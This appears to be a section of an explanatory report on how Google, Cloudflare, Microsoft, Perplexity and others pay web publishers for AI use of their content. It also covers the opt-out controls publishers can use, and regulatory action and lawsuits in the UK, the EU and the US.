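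Through Extended News Previews, Google pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their content in Search. Erickson wrote that this includes display in Search's generative AI features. Google was therefore already paying many of them for some appearances in AI answers when the contribution pilot became public. The pilot pays for the content's influence on the answer rather than for its display.

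The third programme is the News AI pilot, which Google announced on 10 December 2025. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) describes two features that Google was testing with the participants. One puts AI-written overviews of articles on a publication's page in Google News, and the other offers audio briefings. Google pays for delivery methods that include APIs, which let its software collect articles directly from a publisher's systems.

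The Financial Times joined in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jon Slade, described a deal "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects" (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers as FT joins AI pilot*). Google had avoided the word "licensing". At the same event, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, said Google was testing different kinds of deal and planned both a "slightly more scaled approach" and more focused agreements. The "more scaled approach" could describe the contribution pilot, but she didn't mention it by name.

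The News AI pilot grew from more than 200 publications in June to 400 by 15 October, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot program* (2026). Members include CNN, Axios and Forbes, along with local American outlets such as the Texas Tribune and Oil City News, as Ishii (2026) reported in *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大*. Google hasn't yet introduced the programme in Japan.

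These figures count publications, and a single company can own dozens of local papers, so there may be far fewer separate deals. Google did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026).

### The request for broader rights

On 25 June 2026, The Information cited an unnamed source who said Google was asking publishers it wanted in the News AI pilot for broad rights over how it uses their content, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training or Lose Fees*. Those rights could include training AI models.

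The report also said that publishers that stayed out would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for letting Google feature their articles in Google News, because Google planned to end the older programme that pays it. PYMNTS doesn't name that programme, but the description fits News Showcase.

In the reply PYMNTS quotes, Google said that people's news preferences were changing and that it had been expanding its partnerships through the News AI pilot. It did not address the training rights or the fee.

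Google's public wording has shifted in a way consistent with the report. In December 2025 Stein and Zaidi wrote that Google pays for "extended display rights". By June, Erickson was writing about "enhanced content rights", and Reuters used the same phrase in October. A "content right" could include training a model on an article, which a right to display it normally doesn't. The change doesn't prove that the contracts include training, and different members may have negotiated different terms.

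If the report is right, a publisher that already receives the annual fee should be careful about counting the new payment as extra income. Suppose it now gets $200,000 a year from Google for its articles in Google News, and Google offers $220,000 a year for joining the News AI pilot and granting training rights. Once the old fee ends, the publisher will be only $20,000 a year better off, in return for rights that it might have sold to another company. But if it refuses the offer, it will lose the $200,000 a year it gets now.

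Such a contract would also be hard to reconcile with Carter's testimony in January that Google should not have to license freely available material for training. Google could say that it was paying for display and delivery, with training as one of several rights in the package. The publisher would then be unable to tell how much of the payment, if any, was for training.

### How the contribution pilot compares

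The News AI pilot and the AI contribution pilot are different schemes, although Google calls both pilots and uses both to pay publishers in connection with AI.

| | Negotiated licence | News AI pilot | AI contribution pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | The rights named in the contract | Enhanced content rights, special delivery and help with test features | Significant influence on AI answers |
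| Who sets the price | Both sides, by negotiation | Google and the publisher, by agreement | Google |
| Predictable income? | Mostly, until the term ends | Unknown | No, payments change from month to month |
| Who can get in | Mostly large publishers | News publications that reach an agreement with Google | Publishers that Google invites, including niche sites |
| Rights the publisher gives up | Those named in the contract | Broad rights, possibly including training, according to The Information | Unknown, because the Program Terms are not public |

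Google pays publishers for the right to display news content through News Showcase and Extended News Previews, as it does in the News AI pilot. It hasn't published enough about the fees in either programme to show how far publishers can negotiate them.

Predictable income is the main attraction of a fixed fee. A publisher with a three-year licence at $60,000 a year can hire a reporter and know the money will be there in the third year. A participant in the contribution pilot can't plan that way, even if it earns the same amount in a given year.

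A fixed fee gives the publisher certainty, but it doesn't rise if AI products start using its content more. Suppose an AI company pays $100,000 a year for display rights and uses the publisher's articles in 10 million answers in the first year, which works out to one cent per answer. If it uses them in 40 million answers in the third year, the publisher gets a quarter of a cent per answer. At a steady price per contribution, the publisher would have earned four times as much in the third year as in the first. It would have earned less if use had fallen, and Google hasn't promised a steady price.

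A small site outside the news business can't join a programme for news publications, and it has little chance of a licence unless it belongs to a group like Future. The larger publishers that turned down the contribution pilot can compare its payments with what Amazon and Meta are paying.

A news publisher might be able to join both the News AI pilot and the contribution pilot, although Erickson said the contribution pilot was for websites "beyond news" and Google hasn't published a rule on overlap. A publisher offered both has good reason to compare the contracts before signing either. If the News AI contract already lets Google use the publisher's articles to ground AI answers, Google could argue that it has paid for that use and owes nothing more under the contribution pilot.

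## Payment per crawl, per use and by revenue share

Sites too small to negotiate a licence can also charge AI companies outside the pilot. Since 2025, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Perplexity and others have launched schemes that don't require each publisher to negotiate separately. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a guide to them from Prebid, whose software is widely used for advertising auctions. Besides negotiated licences, the guide describes three models. An AI company can pay each time its crawler fetches a page, pay each time it uses the page, or give publishers a share of its revenue.

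### Pay per crawl

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. More than 20% of websites route their traffic through Cloudflare's network, so the company can stop a crawler before it reaches their pages. This puts Cloudflare in a good position to charge for crawler visits. Its Pay Per Crawl system began as a private beta on 1 July 2025, the day it published *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025).

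Site owners choose whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. An AI company that wants to buy pages registers with Cloudflare, and its crawler signs its requests to identify itself. TelecomTalk's *Cloudflare Launches Pay Per Crawl to Help Publishers Monetise AI Access* describes two ways to buy a page. The crawler can request the page, receive a refusal that includes the price, sent under HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and then repeat the request with payment. Alternatively, it can include the most it will pay in its first request. If a page costs $0.002, a crawler with a limit of $0.003 gets it immediately. Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays the publisher.

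In December 2025, Cloudflare gave crawlers a list of the sites that charge, which they previously had to find by trial and error. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) also now lets publishers vary the price by content, with a minimum of $0.001 per page.

Pay Per Crawl was still in closed beta in November 2026, according to Rijo's summary of the guide. Cloudflare hasn't published the share it keeps or named any crawler that pays. PPC Land's account of the launch lists crawlers from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Perplexity, but a publisher can set a price for a crawler even if its owner doesn't intend to pay. Amazon's cloud business offers a similar charge per request through its CloudFront network and settles it in stablecoins, digital tokens that normally keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.

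The main advantage of charging per fetch is that publishers can check the bill without relying on the buyer's count, because each charge corresponds to a request in their own server logs.

Payment per crawl covers only the fetch, so an AI company can keep a copy of the page and use it in any number of answers without paying again. It may not need to visit the site at all, because data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily copy the web on a large scale and resell what they collect. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, cites an estimate that this trade is worth about $1 billion, very little of which reaches publishers. He also cites DataDome's finding that scraping rose 185% in a year, though DataDome sells protection against bots and so has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Publishers also can't charge a bot that disguises itself as a human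 visitor.

### Cloudflare's move to paying per use

A year after launching Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare called crawling "a crude measure of value". Conroy pointed out in *Making AI search smarter*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement, that an AI company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare's data suggested that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots went to pages that hadn't changed since the last visit.

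Cloudflare therefore began turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, starting with two small AI search companies. Ceramic.ai pays publishers that opt in when their content appears in its search results. You.com lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. PPC Land noted that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either arrangement.

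Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing, payouts and reporting. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) also describes payment for uses "that buyers report".

Payment per use has a serious weakness, because the buyer counts the uses it has to pay for. A publisher's logs show when a crawler took a page, but not how many answers later used it, because the answers are generated on the AI company's computers. Cloudflare's dashboard shows publishers which pages bots visit most and how many human visitors AI services send back, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A publisher could use it to spot an implausible report, such as one listing no uses of a heavily crawled page, but not to prove the report wrong.

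Ceramic's payment per "use" is for an appearance in search results, and the program that reads those results may ignore most of them. Conroy expects agents to search dozens of times to answer a single question, so a page that appeared in ten of those searches could earn ten payments without influencing the answer. Google's rule of significant contribution is stricter. But Ceramic shows publishers in its programme the main queries that led to their content, the page and snippet that appeared, and their average position in the results. Google shows pilot participants no such detail about their earnings.

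Cloudflare is also testing a wider system, the Monetization Gateway, which lets a site charge any program for a web page, a dataset or a software tool. Cloudflare opened a waiting list in July, with payments in stablecoins through an open protocol called x402 (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). The gateway reached closed beta on 30 September and accepts applications from sellers based in the United States. *Monetization Gateway beta* (Cloudflare, 2026) lists early sellers including Ceramic, the investors' social network Stocktwits and Cloudflare's own AI service. They sell things like data connections and access to AI models, so their participation is little evidence that anyone will buy ordinary articles this way.

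Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). The hints are meant to avoid wasted crawling. If they work, a publisher that charges per crawl will have fewer crawls to charge for.

### Microsoft's marketplace

Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace lets AI developers license articles from many publishers. Each publisher lists its content and sets the terms of use. A developer picks the content it needs, for instance to ground answers about medicine, and its system draws on that content. The publisher then receives payment and a report on how the developer's product used the content.

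Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (February 2026) promises payment based on "delivered value" but doesn't define the phrase. According to Technology Record's *New Microsoft platform lets publishers set terms for AI content use*, publishers set their own prices and can see how often AI products use their content, how it shapes responses and where demand is highest. Technology Record is published with Microsoft's support, so its description is best treated as Microsoft's own account.

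It isn't clear how a publisher can set the price if payment depends on value that somebody else measures. Perhaps the publisher names a price per unit and Microsoft counts the units. The publisher would then know its rate but still depend on Microsoft's count. That would improve on Google's pilot, in which Google controls both the rate and the count.

Microsoft designed the marketplace with The Associated Press, Condé Nast, People Inc, Vox Media and several other large American publishers. It says publishers of all sizes will be able to take part. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was the first product to use the licensed content, and Yahoo was among the first outside buyers. In February, Microsoft still called the scheme a pilot, and it announced no prices or payouts.

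Microsoft thus runs a market in which it is also a customer, but a publisher there can hope to sell the same article to several companies, whereas the contribution pilot has only one buyer. The marketplace also concentrates on premium content, much of it behind paywalls. Developers can't simply crawl paywalled articles, so the publishers of those articles start from a stronger bargaining position than sites that are free to read.

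### Shares of revenue

Perplexity announced the best-documented revenue share in August 2025. Its Comet Plus subscription costs $5 a month, of which publishers get 80% and Perplexity keeps 20% for computing costs, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). Each subscriber therefore adds $4 a month to a pool that Perplexity divides according to the traffic each publisher's content drives.

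Perplexity counts three kinds of traffic, which Search Engine Journal quotes as "human visits, search citations, and agent actions". Digiday lists crawler traffic instead of search citations. The difference matters because a crawler can visit a page that Perplexity never cites. Publishers apply by email.

If Comet Plus had 10,000 subscribers, the month's pool would be $40,000, and a publisher with 1% of the traffic that counts toward payment would earn $400. If every publisher's traffic doubled the next month but the number of subscribers stayed the same, that publisher would still earn $400. A pool keeps the AI company's bill from growing with use, but publishers bear the risk that the product won't sell.

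Digiday reported that Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers. Subscriptions alone would produce that much if about 885,000 people paid for a full year. The sum doesn't establish how much any publisher received.

Publishers paid by revenue share can lose that income when an AI company changes its plans. An earlier Perplexity programme had dozens of partners, including Der Spiegel, and promised them a share of advertising revenue as part of its offer. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Perplexity has since dropped advertising out of concern for users' trust, leaving no advertising revenue to share.

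ProRata, which splits AI search revenue equally with publishers, divides the publishers' half by estimated contribution to each answer. In the game example, the blog post with the warning about the key gets neither a link nor a visit, so it might earn nothing from Perplexity, but ProRata's method could credit it. However, publishers can't verify ProRata's scores with their own analytics, as they can with visits.

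Both companies have to sell a product before they have revenue to share. Half of a small search engine's revenue can easily be less than a tiny fraction of Google's, so comparing these offers by percentage alone can mislead publishers.

### Licence terms that software can read

A site can also state its terms in a form that any crawler can read. The best-known standard is Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of web publishers and technologists introduced in September 2025. The site adds a line to robots.txt, the file websites traditionally use to tell crawlers where they may go. The line points to a licence file, which lists the permitted uses and the price of each. An AI company that accepts the terms can obtain a licence and have its crawler present it when fetching pages.

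Under RSL, a site can ask for a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee for each inference, meaning each time an AI system uses the content to produce a response. It can also ask only for attribution, or for nothing.

The RSL standard is easy to adopt because it does little more than state a site's price and terms. It doesn't count uses, collect money or stop a crawler that ignores it. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium backed RSL at its launch, but no major AI company had agreed to pay under it. To enforce its terms, a site needs to block unlicensed crawlers through a network like Cloudflare's or take legal action.

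Collective licensing addresses the shortage of buyers more directly. Songwriters have long let a single society license their music to thousands of radio stations and bars, because no songwriter could negotiate with each of them. The same arrangement would let an AI company license content from many websites with one contract. On 12 November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo is only one buyer, but it also buys through Microsoft's marketplace, so it does appear to want licensed content.

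### Who gains from each unit of payment

Three hypothetical pages show how much the unit of payment matters. The first explains how to reset an unusual boiler. An AI company fetches it once, keeps a copy and uses it in 5,000 answers. The second is a town's events calendar, which the crawler fetches 5,000 times because it keeps changing, though no one asks about it. The third is a pancake recipe that also appears on nine other sites. The company fetches it ten times, and its system retrieves all ten copies for each of 5,000 answers.

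Suppose the company pays a tenth of a cent (1) for each fetch, (2) for each page it retrieves for an answer, or (3) for each answer, divided according to contribution.

| | Boiler guide | Events calendar | Pancake recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches | 1 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Answers | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Income per fetch | $0.001 | $5 | $0.01 |
| Income per use | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Income by contribution | $5 | $0 | $0.50 |

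Payment per fetch pays more for the unused calendar than for the boiler guide, which is the kind of mismatch Cloudflare complains about. However, the calendar probably wouldn't keep earning its $5, because once each fetch cost money, the company would soon stop buying a page it never used.

The recipe example shows how payment per use differs from payment for contribution. For ten copies of one recipe, the company would pay $50 in total if it paid per use, but only $5 if it paid by contribution, with each site getting $0.50. In the pilot, the recipe's owner might receive less than that.

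The recipe's owner would struggle to earn money under any of these schemes. If the owner charges and the other nine sites don't, the AI company can use one of theirs. Pachal reports that the media analyst Brian Morrissey thinks most publishers' content isn't distinctive enough to sell, since an AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe. But Pachal thinks the brokers' success shows that there is a market for web content, in which buyers have so far set the price. Both can be true, because brokers sell a huge collection of pages, and a buyer may value the collection highly while caring little about any one page.

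The best payment model for a publisher therefore depends on what it publishes. A site with rare, durable information, like the boiler guide, should prefer payment per use or for contribution. A site with constantly changing pages, such as live prices or scores, can do well from payment per fetch if AI products need the updates. A fixed-fee licence pays the same for all three pages, which makes it attractive to a publisher with a large archive if AI systems use only a small part of it.

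### The example site at Cloudflare's minimum price

Pay Per Crawl is the only one of these schemes with a published unit price that the example site can use. At the minimum price of $0.001, a million paid fetches would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. At the lowest reported rate, the site would earn at most about the same amount in a year from Google's pilot.

A million fetches a year is about 2,740 a day. If the site had 5,000 pages, crawlers would have to pay for each one 200 times a year. To recover the $60,000 it loses to AI answers in the middle case, the site would need 60 million paid fetches at the minimum price, or one million at six cents each.

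The minimum also looks low compared with advertising income. A thousand fetches would earn a publisher $1, while Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put typical advertising income at about $9 to $31 per thousand page views.

The owner can't estimate this income by counting the crawlers that visit now, because most of them have never had to pay. In July 2025, Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor the company sent back, and OpenAI's fetched 1,091, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land. At the minimum price, Anthropic would have paid $38 per visitor and OpenAI $1.09. Neither would be likely to keep crawling at that rate. If a paying crawler skipped only the half of its visits that found nothing new, the site's $1,000 would fall to $500.

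### The schemes side by side

Joining the pilot doesn't appear to prevent a site from charging other companies, although the unpublished Program Terms could restrict this. The schemes mostly involve different buyers, so a publisher may be able to use several at once. According to Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, the pilot differs from its closest rivals mainly in compensation, the site owner's control and reporting. The table also covers the other schemes and the fixed-fee licence.

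| Scheme | Unit paid for | Who measures | Who sets the price | Can the publisher check? | Who can join | Published price or reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI contribution pilot | Significant contribution to an answer | Google | Google | No, it sees only a monthly total | Publishers that Google invites | From under $1,000 over several months to over $1 million a year |
| Cloudflare Pay Per Crawl | Fetch of a page | Cloudflare | Publisher | Yes, in its own logs | Sites accepted into the closed beta | At least $0.001 per fetch |
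| Cloudflare Pay Per Use | Use, as the AI company defines it | AI company | Mainly the AI company, which brings its own payment model | Only against the company's reports | Cloudflare customers, in beta | No prices disclosed at the July 2026 announcement |
| Microsoft's marketplace | "Delivered value" | Microsoft, apparently | Publisher | Partly, through usage reports | Publishers of all sizes in principle | None announced in February 2026 |
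| Perplexity Comet Plus | Share of visits, citations and agent actions | Perplexity | Perplexity | Partly, since visits appear in its own analytics | Publishers that apply and are accepted | 80% of a $5 monthly subscription, and a $42.5 million pool |
| ProRata | Share of estimated contribution | ProRata | ProRata | Not independently | Publishers that sign up with ProRata | 50% of AI search revenue |
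| RSL | Whatever the site's licence specifies | Depends on the unit | Publisher, if a buyer accepts | Depends on the unit | Any website | No standard price |
| Fixed-fee licence | Named rights for a set period | Usually no measurement needed | Both sides, by negotiation | Yes, the fee is in the contract | Mostly large publishers | Over $250 million over five years in the largest case described |

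## Whether a publisher can refuse, and what the law requires

A site on Cloudflare's network can block crawlers whose operators don't pay. Few sites can realistically block Google's search crawler, because Google uses the pages it collects for both AI answers and ordinary results, and a site that blocks it gives up both. For two years after AI Overviews launched, the main alternative was to limit the snippets Google could show, which also made a site's ordinary results less informative.

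### The Search generative AI control

On 3 June 2026, Google began testing a setting in Search Console that lets a site opt out of Google's AI answers while staying in ordinary search results. The setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. It doesn't cover the Gemini app.

Sites are included by default. If an owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in these AI features and stops using its pages to ground their answers. The site then gets no visits or impressions from the features. The change usually takes a day or two, although cached copies of some pages can last longer.

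An owner can also exclude part of a site. Each section follows the setting of the section above it unless the owner changes it, so a publisher that keeps its product tests in one folder could exclude only that folder.

Google says it doesn't use the setting as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. An outsider would struggle to check this because rankings constantly change for other reasons. Even if it is true, a page can stay first in the ordinary results and still lose readers to the AI answer above it.

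Google first offered the setting to a small group of UK site owners and promised a worldwide release without giving a date. In late July, Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, still described the setting as available only to some owners.

### Google-Extended

Google-Extended is an older control that a site sets in its robots.txt file. It covers the training of Google's Gemini models and grounding outside Search, including in the Gemini app. The new setting doesn't affect training. Google directs site owners to Google-Extended even if they only want to limit training of the models that write AI answers in Search.

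The pilot pays for content in both Search and the Gemini app, so a publisher that wants to withhold everything the pilot pays for needs both controls.

| Step | Ordinary results | AI answers in Search | Answers in the Gemini app | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the site in Search Console | Stays in | Out | Stays in | No effect |
| Block Google-Extended | Stays in | Stays in | Out | Out from then on |
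| Do both | Stays in | Out | Out | Out from then on |
| Leave the pilot | Stays in | Apparently stays in, unpaid | Apparently stays in, unpaid | No apparent effect |

Blocking Google-Extended doesn't undo past training. Google told the UK's competition regulator that it couldn't feasibly remove content already added to the models behind its search answers.

Google-Extended also doesn't let a site refuse training while allowing grounding. Many publishers asked the regulator to separate the two. Google objected that publishers could then "free-ride" by collecting traffic from grounded answers while withholding the training material that makes such products possible. The regulator did not separate them, so a pilot participant that blocks training presumably also gives up its earnings from the Gemini app.

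### Three choices for the example site

The example site from earlier sections can stay in AI answers without pay, join the pilot if Google invites it, or opt out. In the middle case, searches with AI answers bring the site $60,000 a year, instead of the $120,000 they would bring if Google showed no such answers. Suppose that $6,000 of the $60,000 comes from clicks on links inside the AI answers, and that the pilot would pay $900.

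If Google's AI answers stay in place without the site, the three choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Yearly income from these searches |
|---|---|
| Stay in, unpaid | $60,000 |
| Stay in and join the pilot | $60,900 |
| Opt out | $54,000 |

Opting out pays only if it removes some of the AI answers. Suppose the site regains all its lost clicks wherever an answer disappears. It would then do better by leaving than by joining the pilot if its exit removed the AI answer from more than about 10% of these searches. That threshold would rise to about a third if half of the $60,000 came through links in AI answers.

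For a site at the low end of the pilot's payments, the choice depends almost entirely on traffic. Without the $900, the first threshold would fall only from about 10.5% to 9%.

A publisher can test exclusion before deciding for the whole site by excluding one folder for several months and comparing its traffic with that of a similar folder that stays in. A pilot participant might also learn roughly how much the folder earns, which the earnings panel doesn't show because it doesn't break payments down by page. If earnings fell by half after a site excluded its repair guides, the guides had probably earned much of the money. Participants report monthly swings in earnings, which would make a small fall hard to interpret. The Program Terms are unpublished and might restrict such a test.

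### Why one exit may change little

Google warns site owners that after they opt out, AI answers will still include content from other sites, which may resemble theirs. In the game example, sites A and B have the same walkthrough. If A opts out, Google's systems can take the steps from B, and the answer is as good as before. A loses its link and any payment, and the player still has no reason to visit A.

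Even a unique source may not get its readers back by opting out. If the blogger opts out, the answer loses the warning about the key, but the player has no reason to look for a warning they don't know exists. The owner of the only guide to resetting an unusual boiler is in a stronger position, because without that guide Google may have no useful answer to show, and people would have to click through to it.

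The boiler guide's advantage lasts only until another site rewrites the guide and does not opt out of AI answers. Copyright generally protects a guide's wording but not its facts, so the owner may have no claim against a competitor that explains the same steps in its own words.

Publishers would have more power if they left together. If both A and B opted out, the answer's quality would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. But each publisher that leaves gives the others more reason to stay. Once B has gone, A is the only source of the walkthrough, so its Shapley value doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If Google paid a fixed price per unit of contribution, A's payment for the answer would double too.

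### The UK's conduct requirement

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA impose rules on how Google behaves. The CMA's decision of 3 June, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), requires Google to let publishers withhold their search content from its generative AI. Most of the rules took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages.

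The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI answers shown to people in the UK. If the example site is American, the rules cover the use of its content in answers shown in the UK but not in the US. Google may choose to offer the same controls everywhere.

Google must not lower a site's ranking, or display its ordinary results differently, because the site has opted out. The CMA also added a provision against retaliation, because publishers might fear that Google would lower their rankings in other countries. A second set of rules, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), takes effect on 17 December and requires Google to rank results objectively and without discrimination, including in AI features. According to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*, it will also stop Google from ranking a publisher differently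 because of a commercial agreement. Joining the pilot should then not affect a site's ranking in the UK.

Google may not get around a publisher's opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it may still use a copy of the content found in an open-source dataset. Publishers also can't opt out of AI Overviews or AI Mode without opting out of the other. Several wanted separate controls because AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page that they felt unable to leave them. The CMA decided that separate controls could make the system too complicated.

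Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Separate crawlers would have let publishers see in their own logs what Google was collecting for each purpose. The CMA judged that this would work about as well as better controls but cost more.

### Attribution and "significant contribution"

The decision also requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google may consider design and user experience, so it doesn't have to link to every page that influenced an answer.

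An earlier draft of the guidance referred to content that makes a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that such content was inherently difficult to identify and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA removed the phrase, citing its ambiguity and the technical challenge.

Yet Google pays publishers in the pilot when their content "contributes significantly" to a response. Google could sincerely hold both positions, because users see a wrong link immediately, while a monthly payment can be based on estimates whose errors partly cancel out. But a publisher that doubts its payment can now cite Google's own statement that significant contributions are hard to identify.

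Google must also give publishers figures for impressions, clicks and click-through rates in AI features, and let them tell which visits came from those features. It began adding clicks to its reports on 1 December, two days before the rules took effect, so the deadline may well explain the timing. The decision does not require Google to tell a publisher how much its pages contributed to an answer.

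### What the UK decided about payment

The CMA did not require Google to pay publishers, and it set no price. It expects the opt-out to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". Some respondents argued that the opt-out would not be enough because few publishers could afford to use it. They asked for faster work on fair payment terms.

The CMA replied that it would monitor whether publishers can secure fair payment and would introduce further measures "if needed". Google must report on its compliance every six months for the first year, including how many publishers use the controls.

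The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, had raised a more basic objection in March, when the rules were still proposals. Its *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) argued that the rules did not address the causes of Google's market power. The example site's figures support this concern. If most searchers use Google and other sites can supply the same facts, the right to leave is of little use to one publisher, even if the setting works well.

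### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses online content for AI. One of its concerns is that publishers may be unable to refuse this use without losing their place in Google Search. Google can now point to the new control, so the Commission has been asking publishers whether it is useful.

The European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July, with answers due by 28 August, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026), which appeared after the questionnaire became public in September. The Commission asked whether publishers would opt out and what would lead them to do so, according to Pixel Magazine's *Bruxelas quer saber se o "opt-out" de IA da Google é fachada* (2026), which cites Reuters. It also asked about Google's decision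 to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode into one product called AI Search. Merging them would make it harder to argue for separate controls.

Pixel Magazine calls it "soft blackmail" if a publisher can't leave AI answers without risking a sharp fall in traffic. Whether that label fits depends on why traffic falls. Google would be punishing publishers if it demoted sites that left, but if readers used an AI answer based on other sites instead, the publishers would be losing traffic to a competitor, though one that also controls the results page.

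French publishers have asked for payment more directly. In August, following a July ruling against Meta, a press trade association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October, five French publisher groups added evidence to the Commission's investigation (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, but publishers wouldn't receive the fine. They would benefit only if the Commission also made Google change how it treats them.

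### Lawsuits in the United States

On 30 September 2026, US judge Amit Mehta dismissed lawsuits against Google by Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns Variety, Billboard and Rolling Stone. The companies argued that Google had used its power in search to get content for its AI products without paying (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). They relied on competition law, so the judge did not have to decide whether AI Overviews infringe copyright.

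One of the publishers' claims was reciprocal dealing, in which a company does business with a partner only if the partner gives it something in return. They said they let Google copy their pages in return for visitors, and that Google was now also demanding material for AI answers. Mehta found no such agreement. He wrote that the publishers only expected Google to send them traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

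These publishers therefore could not enforce the older exchange of content for visitors under competition law. Pilot participants do have an agreement with Google, the Program Terms, but nothing public suggests that it promises any traffic.

The companies also accused Google of tying, or forcing a customer to take one product to get another. The claim failed because they hadn't shown that search and its AI answers are separate products, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026). Mehta also found that they had defined the market too vaguely to support a claim of attempted monopolisation. He did not rule on their state-law claims, so they would normally be free to bring those in a state court.

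The reported grounds for the ruling concern what these two companies failed to allege, which is narrower than Bryant's summary that competition law doesn't apply to AI Overviews. *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) reports that Mehta also acknowledged that publishers were suffering harm.

The same judge had been willing to rule against Google in August 2024, when he found that it held an illegal monopoly in search. In March 2026 he dismissed a similar case by two small newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers (PPC Land, *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers antitrust case against Google*). They too had failed to show that Google's search and AI products were separate (Mealey's, *Judge Dismisses Publishers’ AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google*, 2026).

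The new control could make a future tying claim even harder, because a publisher that can opt out of AI answers and stay in search can't easily argue that Google forces it to accept both. It would have to show that opting out is impossible in practice, which is close to what the Commission is asking about.

### The "legal fig leaf" argument

Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot looked more like "a legal fig leaf" than a meaningful payout. They suspect Google could use small payments to publishers to convince regulators that it treats them fairly, and so avoid an order to pay more.

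The UK decision gives Google a reason to make deals with publishers. The CMA plans to treat such deals as a possible sign that its rules are working, and it will consider stronger measures only if necessary. About 100 publishers have accepted the pilot's terms. If the CMA only counted agreements, these would help Google's case against stronger measures even if most paid very little.

The timing also fits, since Google probably began the tests between autumn 2025 and mid-April 2026, when the UK gave it strategic market status and the Commission opened its investigation. But Microsoft was preparing its marketplace and large publishers were selling licences to other AI companies, so Google also had commercial reasons to experiment with payment.

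Google's secrecy makes it less likely that the pilot is mainly for show. Google barely mentioned the pilot in public until reporters found it. The CMA's published decision doesn't mention it either, although the decision omits some confidential material. Google could have told regulators about the pilot privately, but a company that wanted credit for paying publishers would normally tell the public too.

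The payments would also be a weak defence if a regulator looked at the amounts, and the CMA can require Google to disclose what participants earn. A payment equal to less than 0.1% of a site's advertising revenue would be a poor example of fair remuneration, although Google could reply that advertising revenue is the wrong measure of what the content is worth to an AI answer. In the American cases, Google won without having to prove that it paid anyone.

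Paying publishers voluntarily doesn't amount to an admission by Google that the law requires payment. Some publishers still see the pilot as helping their side, because a company that pays for content has accepted that the content has a price. The Information described the pilot as a further shift towards paying publishers, and Brooker reported that in June Google accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with them. But Google has paid for news content since it launched News Showcase in 2020, and it has still refused to pay for other uses.

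The more useful concession may be that contributions to AI answers can be measured. If regulators ever propose compulsory payment for these contributions, Google could object that nobody can measure them. It made a similar objection about attribution, and the CMA accepted it. But the objection becomes harder to make the longer Google calculates payments for about 100 publishers.

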